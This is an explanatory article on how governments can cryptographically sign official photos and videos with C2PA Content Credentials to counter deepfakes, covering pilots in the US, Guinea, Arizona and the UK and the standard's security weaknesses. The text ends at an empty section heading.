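# Cryptographic authentication of official government communications against deepfakes

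## How can a government sign a video, and what does the signature prove?

Cryptographic authentication of official communications means attaching a digital signature to a government's statements, photographs and videos so that anyone who receives a copy can check which office released it and whether anyone has changed it since. The mathematics is decades old and already secures web browsing and signed PDF documents. Its use for official media is newer, and the main reason for it is deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

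A deepfake can be cheap and quick to make. On the morning of January 20, 2024, a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI software. About 75 minutes later, the magician sent back a recording of the script in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden, for $150. The next evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the recording, which told likely Democratic voters to "save your vote for the November election". Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a well-known local Democrat who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. These details come from *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the order in which the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined him $6 million. A jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and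 impersonating a candidate, and according to Insurance Journal (2025) he refuses to pay either the fine or the $22,500 that a federal court awarded to three voters.

The White House press secretary confirmed on Monday, a day after the call, that it was fake, but voters had to rely on her statement.

One response to such a recording is detection, which means searching it for traces of how it was made. The audio-security firm Pindrop did this with the New Hampshire call and traced the voice to ElevenLabs software. Detection has to keep up with generators as they improve. Authentication instead marks the originals. Even a flawless clone of the president's voice does not give a forger the press office's secret key, so authentication does not depend on how good the fake is. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI-generated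 content multiplies, the priority must be "certifying reality itself". But authentication covers only what an office has signed, and helps only people who check. It would have done little in New Hampshire, where Biden had recorded no message to sign and voters heard a voice on the phone, with no file to inspect.

Most public bodies that have tried signing have used the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021 to unify the technical work of two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC (C2PA, 2021). Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. In February 2026, C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard.

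### Hashes, signatures, certificates and trust lists

Suppose a president records a 90-second video statement, and the press office has finished editing it and exported it as a single file.

The office's software first computes a hash of the file, which is a short, fixed-length fingerprint. With SHA-256, one of three hash algorithms that C2PA allows, the hash is 256 bits long regardless of the video's length. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, and blind guessing would take on the order of 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. The hash can therefore stand in for the whole video during verification.

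A forger can compute a hash for a fake video, so the press office needs a digital signature to show where a video came from. The office generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it guards and a public key that it hands out. A signing function takes the secret key and some data and returns a signature, s = Sign(secret key, data). A checking function, Check(public key, data, s), takes the public key, the same data and the signature and returns yes or no. Anyone can run the check, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes it.

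A forger can generate a key pair in a second and label it "Office of the President", so a checker needs evidence of who owns a public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted authority, that a public key belongs to a named organisation, device or program. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type that secure websites use. The authority's own key often has a certificate from a higher authority, so the checker follows a chain upwards. Certificates expire after a set period, and an authority can revoke, or withdraw, one early if, for example, a thief has copied the secret key.

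The chain ends at a trust list, which is the list of certificate authorities or signers that a checking tool accepts. The forger's home-made certificate doesn't link to anything on that list. C2PA publishes its own trust list, and any certificate authority that meets its policy can apply to join (C2PA, 2025). Checking tools may also accept other lists, and may let users add individual signers to a private list. A government could therefore publish its own list of official signers, but it would have to persuade toolmakers or users to adopt it.

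### What C2PA puts in the file

*Content Credentials* (2026) describes how C2PA's standard packages these parts. The smallest unit is the assertion, a single statement about the file. Two assertions are required, one listing actions such as "created", "edited" or "published", and the other holding the hash of the video. The software then writes and signs a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest. The public name for all this is Content Credentials.

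The signature thus covers the video indirectly, through a series of hashes. If a forger changes a frame, the video no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If the forger corrects that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if the forger also corrects the claim, the signature check fails. The manifest usually sits inside the file it protects, and a file cannot contain its own hash, so the software leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation.

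The signature on the claim often comes from the company whose camera or editing software produced it, because C2PA built its trust list around products. A product must pass the coalition's conformance programme before it can receive a signing certificate. Under C2PA's rules, text that a staff member types in, such as a caption, belongs among the "gathered" assertions, which the standard does not attribute to the signer. A separate specification, CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets a named person or organisation add their own signature inside the manifest. In the example here, the press office runs its own conforming signing service and holds a certificate in its own name. An office that relied on a vendor's tool would need the identity assertion to show citizens its name.

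C2PA calls the hash of the video a hard binding. It matches only one exact file, so if someone saves the president's statement at a lower resolution, the match fails because the bytes differ, even though the words and gestures are unchanged. For streamed video, the software can hash the pieces separately so that a checker can test a portion without having the whole.

A soft binding depends on the picture and sound themselves. It may be a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or a perceptual fingerprint (a value that is the same, or nearly so, for copies that look alike). Soft bindings can survive re-encoding and are used to recover a manifest that has been lost from the file. C2PA forbids using one in place of a hard binding. Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata*, go further and treat a watermark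 as untrusted data that anyone along the way could alter or remove. Their design uses the watermark only to locate the manifest, and trust begins once a checker has fetched the manifest and verified the signature. Both work for Verance, a watermarking company, which makes their caution about watermarks more persuasive.

### From the press office to the citizen

To sign a video, the press office first embeds the watermark, because a watermark changes the picture and would invalidate any hash computed earlier. The software then hashes the file, writes the assertions, assembles the claim and sends it to the hardware module that holds the secret key, which returns the signature. Next, the software asks an outside time-stamping authority to certify that the signature existed at that moment, and stores evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate. The time-stamp is worth adding to official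 records because it keeps the manifest valid after the certificate expires, so a historian can still check the statement decades later. Finally, the office embeds the manifest in the video, puts a second copy in a public repository, and publishes the video.

A few days later, a citizen gets the video from a cousin and opens it in a validator, a tool that checks a manifest and reports the result. The validator finds the most recent manifest in the file and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. It traces the certificate to its trust list, checks the time-stamp and the revocation record, and compares each assertion with its hash in the claim. Then it hashes the video again and compares the new hash with the hard binding. The result depends on which copy of the video the cousin sent.

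| Copy | What the validator finds | What the citizen learns |
|---|---|---|
| Intact signed copy | Signature passes, hash matches | The press office signed this, and nobody has changed it |
| Altered copy that keeps its manifest | Signature passes, hash does not match | Something changed after signing |
| Genuine copy that has lost its manifest | No manifest | Nothing |
| Deepfake that nobody signed | No manifest | Nothing |

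C2PA grades a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted, and separately tests whether the file still matches it. A doctored video can therefore carry a fully trusted manifest if nobody has altered the manifest itself. A validator that showed only the manifest's grade would mislead people, and validators do have flaws, which a later section covers. A failed hash check shows that the file changed, but not how. A forger may have swapped a word, or a phone may have compressed the file to save space. Simmons and Winograd warn that frequent alarms over innocent changes would teach people to ignore the alarms.

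A validator returns the same blank result for a deepfake and for a genuine copy that has lost its manifest. This is the scheme's most important limit, because deepfakes of officials will nearly always be unsigned, and genuine videos often lose their manifests when people post them on social media. A surviving watermark can sometimes distinguish the two. If the validator looks for a watermark and finds one in the genuine copy, it can retrieve the stored manifest. A re-encoded copy will still fail the hard binding, but the manifest can lead the citizen to the original to compare with the copy. If the deepfake is an edited version of the official video, its watermark may also lead to the original, and the comparison will expose the edit. The validator has nothing to look up if the deepfake was made from scratch or the genuine copy has lost its watermark.

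### What a valid signature establishes

When every check passes, the citizen knows that whoever signed the manifest had access to a secret key that an accepted authority has tied to the press office. The citizen also knows that the data the manifest protects has not changed since the signing.

A valid signature does not prove that the president's statement is true or that the filmed event took place. A press office could sign a video it had generated entirely with AI, or real footage cut to mislead, and the validator would return the same result as for an honest recording. As Young and colleagues note, trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Even when the hash covers a photograph's ordinary location data, under C2PA's rules the signer vouches for the location only if the signer has also put it in an assertion.

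The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire were signed. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to a call's caller ID, along with a grade for how well the company has verified the number. Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the network, gave them the highest grade, "A", according to a statement published by the FCC (2024). The FCC alleged that Lingo had made no effort to verify the number and proposed a $2 million fine; the company settled in August 2024. The cryptography correctly identified Lingo as the signer, but Lingo had vouched for a link between caller and number that did not exist. A certificate authority would do the same kind of damage to official video if it issued a certificate in a press office's name to the wrong customer.

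### Why not just use the official website?

Governments already publish on websites that a browser can authenticate. When someone visits the president's site, the browser checks the site's certificate against a trust list, and encryption protects the page in transit. Anyone who doubts a video can look for it there, so a signature inside the file adds little for people willing to do that.

The website's proof covers only the connection, so once a citizen saves the video and forwards it, nothing in the file shows where it came from. A signed manifest can travel with the file, which lets a newsroom or social media platform automatically check a copy that has been forwarded many times. The signature also adds some protection if an intruder takes over the web server. The browser would authenticate a fake video posted there just as it would a real one, but the intruder could not sign the fake as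 long as the office kept its secret key on a separate machine. If the government later regrets the statement and deletes the page, a signed copy saved by a citizen would still pass the check and could be used as evidence that the office signed it.

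## What have governments ordered, and what have they put into use?

Executive Order 14110, an order on AI policy that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set out a plan to authenticate official content across the US federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, about five months before the deadline for telling agencies how to authenticate their own photographs and videos. A US embassy in West Africa, the Arizona Secretary of State and the UK government have each tried signing some of their media, on a much smaller scale than Biden planned.

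### The federal plan

The plan addresses section 4.5 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). The section applied to content "both synthetic and not synthetic" that the government produced or that others produced for it, so it covered an ordinary recording of a speech as well as an AI-generated illustration. The work had three steps, and the time allowed for each later step began only when the previous one was finished.

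| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department reports on existing standards and tools | 240 days from the order | June 26, 2024 |
| Commerce issues guidance on tools for authenticating content and detecting AI-generated content | 180 days from the report | December 23, 2024 |
| The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating what they publish | 180 days from Commerce's guidance | June 21, 2025 |

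Most of this concerned AI-generated content. The Commerce report had to cover ways of authenticating content, labelling and detecting AI output, and stopping generators from producing child sexual abuse material. Only the third step dealt specifically with official media. Its stated purpose was "strengthening public confidence in the integrity of official United States Government digital content". Before issuing anything, OMB, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, had to consult the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, among others.

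Even if everyone had met the deadlines, the order would not have required any agency to sign a video by June 2025. OMB had to issue guidance to agencies, but section 4.5 set no date by which they had to start authenticating their releases. It also didn't specify a method. It doesn't mention digital signatures or C2PA, and it mentions watermarks only as a way to label AI-generated content. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators, so the FCC, which fined Steve Kramer over the fake Biden call, would not have had to authenticate its own announcements.

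Under another clause, which might have mattered more in the long run, the council that writes federal purchasing rules had to consider changing them to reflect the new guidance, but it did not have to change them. A rule that the government buy only cameras and editing software that can sign their output would have given manufacturers a commercial reason to add the feature.

Commerce's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4) in November 2024. It surveys watermarks, signed metadata and detection methods. If Commerce submitted its report to OMB only then, the last deadline would have moved to November 2025. On either schedule, OMB's guidance was not yet due when Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, though OMB could have issued it early.

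### What officials said about it

Officials described the goal in broader terms than the order did. The White House promised that agencies' use of authentication tools would set an example for companies and other governments. On December 11, 2023, Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science and technology office, told a *Fortune* conference that every citizen should be able to know that an image or video the government releases is authentic. Alexandra Sternlicht (2023), reporting the remarks for *Fortune*, noted that neither Biden nor the order had given much detail on how this would work.

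Prabhakar then presented watermarking as a way to know "whether the media you're looking at is authentic or not". That blurs the difference between identifying AI output and verifying where a video came from. The order defines watermarking as embedding information in the output of AI systems. Such a mark can show that AI made a picture, but the lack of one does not show that a video came from the White House, because a forger can use a generator that adds no mark.

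Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in an interview published less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls that the White House wanted to "essentially cryptographically verify" everything it released, from written statements to videos. He distinguished this from the watermarking work under the order and called it "a longer process" that was "in the works", according to Business Insider's *The White House wants to 'cryptographically verify' videos of Joe Biden* (2024). SC Media's *Deepfake-proofing the president* quotes the interview more fully. In it, Buchanan imagines people knowing that a video of the president is real because "there's some signature in there". He also describes the method as something officials were "trying to explore", which sounds much less advanced than "in the works". He named no standard, checking tool or date. SC Media asked the White House for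 details and got no reply.

Nine months later, on November 20, 2024, with two months left in the administration, the State Department announced a task force of several agencies to work with other countries on technical standards for showing how digital content was made or altered. The department's *United States Interagency Task Force to Advance International Engagement on Content Authentication* (2024) calls applying such measures to official content "a pivotal part of the task force's mission". MeriTalk's *State Dept Leading Interagency Effort on AI Content Transparency* noted that it was unclear which agencies would belong or whether companies would take part. Neither Buchanan in his interview nor the State Department in its announcement pointed to a White House release that already carried a signature.

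In section 1524 of the defence authorisation act for 2024, which Biden signed in December 2023, Congress separately required the Defense Department to teach a course on content provenance at its school for public affairs staff. The department also had to run a pilot applying open industry standards to the photographs and videos it releases to the public, and to report to Congress on both. Because these duties are in a statute, Trump's revocation of the executive order left them in force.

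In January 2025 the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts recommended the technology to others in *Content Credentials: Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era*, an information sheet on preserving provenance data. They favoured "durable" Content Credentials, which back up the signed manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint.

### The US Embassy in Guinea

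At the end of April 2025, three months after the revocation, the US embassy in Conakry, Guinea, put that combination into use. It began adding watermarks and Content Credentials to the photographs of American officials that it posted on social media. Digimarc, an American watermarking company, supplied the technology. Dom Guinard, who advises Digimarc and co-chairs C2PA's watermarking group, says the embassy approached the company. His interview is in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, and Digimarc gave its own account in *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025). Digimarc sells the product and the Content Authenticity Initiative exists to promote Content Credentials, so both had reason to present the pilot favorably.

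Facebook shaped the design because it is a main source of news in Guinea and strips Content Credentials from the pictures people post. Guinard says the embassy already knew about C2PA and liked it, but could not make it work for Guineans until the standard allowed for watermarks.

Embassy staff ran each photograph through a tool Digimarc had built for them, which added the invisible watermark and the signed manifest. The published picture also visibly carried the embassy's logo and the address of a checking website. If a Guinean saw the picture on Facebook and doubted it, they could save the file and upload it to the website. The website would look for the watermark and use it to retrieve the manifest that Facebook had removed. The embassy publicised this process in a campaign with the slogan "Vérifier avant de partager" (verify before you share).

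Saving and uploading a picture to check it is a lot to ask of someone on a phone, and most Guineans go online by phone. On a computer, a browser extension can check a picture on the page, but Guinard explains that phone browsers make such extensions hard to build. Digimarc has an app that reads watermarks through a phone's camera, but it can't be used this way on a picture displayed on the same phone. Guinard concedes that saving and uploading is "not the best user experience" and wants browsers and social networks to build the check in.

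The website has one advantage over a general-purpose validator. If someone uploads a picture with valid credentials from another source, the website reports that the credentials are valid but that the picture did not come from the embassy, a feature the embassy specifically requested. A general-purpose validator shows the signer's name, and users must work out whether it is the right one, which is too much to expect of people who are new to the internet.

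Digimarc goes too far in claiming that the watermark lets users confirm that nobody has altered an image. A watermark can survive a malicious edit, so users still have to compare their copy with the embassy's original.

The pilot covered photographs, but the fakes that prompted it were videos. In early 2025, deepfake videos placed France's ambassador and Guinean politicians in compromising scenes, and a separate viral video falsely accused American forces of training Guinean troops to attack civilians. None of these was a doctored photograph of a US official, so signing the embassy's real photographs would not have exposed them. Digimarc was still developing its watermark for video. Digimarc and Guinard also give conflicting accounts of whether anyone had faked embassy material. Digimarc wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet detected a manipulated image from the embassy, while Guinard said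 that a few incidents of counterfeit content had given the embassy the idea for the pilot.

The only result Guinard reports is positive comments on the embassy's social media pages. He doesn't say how many uploads the website received or give a case in which it exposed a fake. He calls the pilot a proof of concept, which seems right, because an embassy's press team managed to run the system but the number of Guineans who used it is unknown.

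### Arizona

Arizona's pilot began a little earlier, on January 13, 2025, the opening day of the state legislature's session. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, the state's chief election officer, announced that his office would put Content Credentials on its images, starting with photographs of the day's events. Staff signed the photographs with Microsoft's Content Integrity Tools and used technology from Truepic, a photo-authentication company, to show the credentials to the public. The office put the pictures in an online gallery of "certified media", which had at least 12 pages.

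Fontes compared the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos" and hoped other leaders would adopt them. His press release, which Truepic reposted as *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), said that the pilot would not eradicate deceptive images, that the office could not always add credentials, and that viewers would not always see them. But it also told voters they could be assured that media from the office with valid credentials was authentic.

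*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a picture from the Arizona pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. It failed in two widely used tools, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify and Adobe's Inspect. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. One co-author works at the National Security Agency, which co-published the encouraging information sheet in the same month that Arizona signed its photographs.

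This is worse than having no credentials. A voter who checked the picture in 2026 would have seen a genuine official photograph fail. Because the office had taught voters to treat a pass as proof of authenticity, some would reasonably take the failure as a sign of tampering. The same problem could affect more serious records. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. If an election office signed those records in the same way, its signatures could fail long before it was allowed to discard them.

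### The United Kingdom

The British trial is the most recent and the least documented. On October 6, 2026, Government Communications, which is part of the Cabinet Office, announced that it would test Content Credentials on "some of our digital content" over the following few weeks. It did not say which departments would take part, what kinds of content it would sign, what name would appear on the signature, or how it would judge whether the trial had worked.

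Unlike the embassy in Conakry, which had its own checking website, the UK government sends citizens, journalists and fact-checkers to free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. This saves the cost of building and maintaining a validator, and people can use the same tool to check content from other sources. But Adobe decides which signers Inspect accepts and how to word the result. Inspect is also one of the two tools in which the Arizona photograph failed. If British certificates lapse in the same way, citizens who follow the government's advice could get the same misleading result.

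The announcement also doesn't mention watermarks, even though Britain's cyber security agency had helped write the 2025 information sheet that favoured them. Without a watermark, Inspect will find no credentials for a government video that has lost its manifest on social media. A journalist who downloads the file from a government website could still check its credentials, but would already know where it came from.

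Government Communications told the public that the credentials would let them check that content "has not been changed in a misleading way". No validator can tell whether a change is misleading, because harmless and malicious changes both fail the hash check. If an editor used software that records its steps, the manifest may list the edits made before signing, but the viewer must still decide whether those edits are misleading.

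## Where does the signing technology fail?

### How a video loses its manifest

Anyone can delete a manifest from a file, and C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard offers no protection against this. Most deletions are unintentional, though. When a press officer uploads a video of the president's statement to a social network, the network makes several versions for different screens and connection speeds. Its software decodes the video, compresses it again and writes a new file, usually without copying the manifest. Copying the manifest wouldn't be enough, because the recompressed bytes no longer match the hash in it.

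Clips have a similar problem, because the press office never signed the new file that a broadcaster makes by taking a ten-second clip from the statement. The broadcaster can use C2PA software to add its own signed manifest that refers back to the original, but a citizen who trims the video on a phone probably won't. A screenshot or a phone recording of a television is also a new file, with no link to the original manifest.

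In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. None of them kept the manifest, and only one told users that the video wasn't real. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61% of the files that carried standard signals of AI origin. The platforms commonly stripped these signals after upload, even though they read some of them.

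Both tests used AI-generated material. Someone who wants to know whether a statement came from the president's office needs the signer's name rather than an AI label. LinkedIn shows who issued a file's credentials, while TikTok and X use credentials only to flag AI content. Young and colleagues describe a California law that requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard provenance data and keep it where technically feasible. The law won't help much if platforms still recompress the video.

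A watermark can survive much of this because it is part of the picture. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) hid a 256-bit signal in 500 AI-generated images, then compressed them, cropped them or put them through a simulated screenshot. They counted the watermark as present if software recovered more than three quarters of the bits, where chance would give about half. Their combined check of watermarks and manifests classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including the degraded ones. However, the test covered only still images and ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, so a watermark protects better against careless handling than against a determined attacker.

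The watermark carries an identifier that a checking tool looks up in an online store of manifests. This works only if the tool searches the right store and someone keeps that store running. The embassy in Guinea handled this with its own checking website. For wider use, Young and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to run such stores and whether to link them into one central collection.

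Watermarks and manifests can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues produced images with valid manifests that recorded ordinary editing and watermarks that marked the same images as AI-generated. Each check passed on its own. They used a certificate they had made themselves, which a validator with a trust list would not have trusted, but a dishonest signer with an accepted certificate could also leave the use of AI out of the manifest. A press office could do so by accident if it edited a photograph with an AI tool and failed to record the step.

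### What the 2026 security analysis tested

A missing manifest leaves the viewer unable to verify a file, but a validator that gives the wrong result could do more harm. Golaszewski and colleagues investigated how that might happen by examining version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme.

They analyzed the specification with CPSA, the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. The researcher writes a formal description of what each party sends and receives, and assumes an attacker who can intercept and alter messages but cannot break the cryptography. The program searches for every essentially different way the exchange could have gone, given what one party has seen. If the validator can accept a file while disagreeing with the signer about something such as when the signing took place, the design itself is flawed, however carefully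 a company writes its software. According to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, earlier critics had pointed to possible problems with C2PA, but none had modelled the specification formally.

Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against two goals that the coalition claims and three that they consider essential.

| Goal | Source | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
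| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect tampering with the credentials |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers |
| Timestamp agreement | Added | Signer and validator agree on the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | Added | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists give the same result |
| Strong file integrity | Added | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file |

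They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals, but the underlying cryptography is sound. A forger without a key still can't sign as the press office, and altering a frame still breaks the hash. All five goals fail because of how C2PA handles revocation, a weakness that matters once an attacker has a compromised key.

### Revocation and the Nikon Z6 III

If a thief copies the press office's key, the office can have its certificate revoked, but a conforming validator doesn't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because a validator that queries an authority about a certificate also reveals that somebody is looking at something signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have validators download a full list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA's specification forbids such lists.

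C2PA relies instead on evidence that a signer can store at the time of signing. Under C2PA, people can go on validating a manifest indefinitely, even if its certificate later expires or the authority revokes it, so a statement that the president signed in March should still pass after the signing key is stolen in June. But a validator also has to reject a fake that the thief signs in July, which it can do only if it checks for revocation and has a reliable date for each signature. Otherwise a forged ceasefire announcement could keep passing after the press office had the certificate revoked, and the office would have to warn people through its website and the press, much as the White House did after the fake Biden call.

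A camera can sign a fake picture even when nobody has stolen its signing key. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III sign photographs, a service it aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. The feature was officially in beta, but anyone with the camera could use it. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would, in at least one situation, sign a picture it should have refused. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, later got his camera to use its own key to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

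Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Cameras that already held certificates could still sign until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (September 22, 2025) quotes a mid-September email in which Nikon told users that the certificates "will be invalidated" and that existing credentials no longer counted as proof of provenance. By September 22, Horshack's images failed validation if a user forced the validator to check for revocation, which validators didn't do by default. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to change that default.

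Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon's email and Horshack's result point to September. September also fits better with the group's remark, in an April 2026 paper, that more than six months had passed. By then, Adobe's Inspect, which the UK government recommends to the public, still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid. Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported the same signature as invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation.

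In C2PA's defence, Nikon's camera had not been through the conformance programme, although Inspect had. Even so, the programme might not have caught the camera's flaw. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines how the product works or its source code.

### Dates, locations and conflicting results

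A time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the time-stamp on an image, and validators displayed the altered date without flagging it. If someone did this to a presidential statement, the words would still be authentic, but a warning given before an attack might appear to date from the day after. Replacing time-stamps also undermines C2PA's approach to stolen keys, which depends on knowing whether a signature came before or after the theft. The press office can reduce the risk by putting the date in an assertion, where the signature covers it, and Golaszewski and colleagues recommend a version of this.

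Location data can be just as unreliable. C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash so that, for example, a photographer can later remove a picture's location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro does this with its GPS data. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. A forger could similarly make a photograph of a president visiting troops appear to come from another country by changing its location data, without altering the picture itself. A press office can avoid the problem by hashing everything except the manifest.

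The press office has less control over the validators. Widely used validators disagreed about whether AI had made an image, as well as about Nikon's certificate. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the conformance programme ensures that products behave "consistently and predictably", which is hard to reconcile with these results. Over six months in 2026, Adobe also disclosed more than 100 security flaws in the open-source libraries on which many C2PA products rely, including some that let a file bypass signature verification. A high count can partly reflect how hard people are looking, but a government that sends citizens to a validator needs to know that the validator's operator installs the fixes.

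Signatures can also expire. Expiry probably contributed to the Arizona photograph's failure, even though time-stamps are meant to guard against it. Changes to trust lists can also break old signatures. C2PA retired its interim list at the end of 2025, around when the photograph failed, but it's unclear whether the two are connected. Besides the 22-month rule for election records, Golaszewski and colleagues cite US rules that require certain financial records to be kept for 25 months and political advertising records for two years. A presidential statement has to last much longer, so an archive would be wise to check the signature as soon as it receives the file and keep its own record of the result.

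### What C2PA has changed

Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but don't say which. C2PA (2026) listed "stronger security" among the changes in 2.3, explaining only that it had updated how tools validate data and detect tampering. According to Young and colleagues, the conformance programme now also assigns security levels to signing certificates, so that a validator can distinguish a well-protected signing service from a weakly protected device. Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

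C2PA released version 2.5 of its specification on October 9, 2026. The full paper analysed version 2.2 and was last revised in June, so its verdict doesn't cover the new version. Even a specification that fixed every flaw would help citizens only after toolmakers adopted it, and Inspect's certification is for version 2.2.

Toolmakers can deal with revocation without waiting for a new version of the specification. C2PA's security guidance already includes revocation among the checks that must succeed before a validator treats content as valid, and it advises against showing users manifest data that fails these checks. If Adobe had followed this guidance, Inspect should have rejected Horshack's image. But the guidance is not binding, and the specification leaves the revocation check optional.

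### Microsoft's route to high confidence

Young and colleagues are more hopeful, though Microsoft, as a co-founder of C2PA, has a stake in the answer. They assumed that a secure online service had created and signed a file with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They then worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various errors and attacks. Twenty of the 60 justified high confidence, and these came down to two situations:

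- The file still has its manifest, the signature passes, and the hash matches.
- The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

When social media sites strip a video's metadata, the second route works only if the hashed content is unchanged. That might be the case if the site has altered nothing else. If Facebook has recompressed the video, the hash no longer matches, and Young and colleagues rate the result as low confidence. They would show such results to forensic specialists but not to the general public. This rule is reasonable for an automatic "verified" label, but it seems too cautious for a presidential statement, which a journalist could still compare with the signed original.

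They also say that validators need trust lists that someone updates after incidents like Nikon's, and that a watermark reader anyone can use needs extra safeguards, because attackers can use it to study the watermark. Young and colleagues expect the most advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints even when all three are state of the art. This matters because foreign governments are among the most likely to forge a president's communications. Still, stripping every mark from a genuine video only makes it unverifiable, which is much easier than passing off a fake as the press office's.

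### Why a press office has it easier than a camera

The person trying to cheat may own the camera, and so have unlimited time to attack the device and the key inside it. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and that makers need to build a protected area into the hardware. Even that may not be enough, because in August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign fabricated images without removing the key from its secure chip. Google acknowledged the weakness but classed a fix as infeasible.

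A press office can keep its signing key in a secured service run by administrators who want it to stay safe. Its signature only has to show that the office released the file, whereas a camera's signature is supposed to show that a lens captured a real scene. Because there is one signer, a government can offer a validator that accepts only official certificates, which C2PA's guidance allows. It can also make that validator check for revocation every time, regardless of what the specification requires.

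Even if the signing key is secure, an attacker can target the computers that send files to the signing service. An intruder who takes over a press officer's computer may not need to steal the key if the service will sign any file that computer sends. The office could require a second person to approve each release, though this would slow emergency announcements somewhat.

### Speeches that other people record

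Protecting the government's key doesn't help with recordings that other people make. When a president speaks at a rally, the press office and broadcasters can sign their own footage, including live video, which C2PA has supported since version 2.3. Most of the hundreds of people filming on their phones won't sign theirs, and one of them may have the only clear recording of what happened.

Two groups published ways around this in 2025 that put the signal in the lighting. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures*, by Schwartz, Yan and colleagues at Columbia University, describes VeriLight, a system at the venue that converts the speaker's identity and facial movements into a short code during the speech. It protects the code cryptographically and transmits it through tiny changes in projected light that cameras record but people don't notice. Anyone with the right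 software can later extract the code from a spectator's video and compare it with the face on the screen. If a forger has changed the speaker's lip movements, the two won't match. Schwartz and colleagues report that VeriLight detected all the falsified videos in their tests.

In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis*, Michael, Hao and colleagues at Cornell made lamps flicker in a pattern that looks like random noise. Someone who knows the pattern can recover from a recording a rough second version of the scene, lit only by those lamps. Where a forger has edited the video, the two versions don't match.

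Neither method would expose a cloned voice in an audio recording, and both require the organisers to set up equipment beforehand. A government could do that in its briefing room, but not at a private dinner where a guest secretly films a minister, who might not want the recording authenticated anyway.

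## Would signatures help the public tell real from fake?

If the press office's key is safe and every validator works correctly, a citizen who finds a valid signature on a video knows that the office released it. But most clips people see will have no signature. How strongly a missing signature suggests a fake depends on how many genuine official clips also lack one.

### What a missing signature tells the viewer

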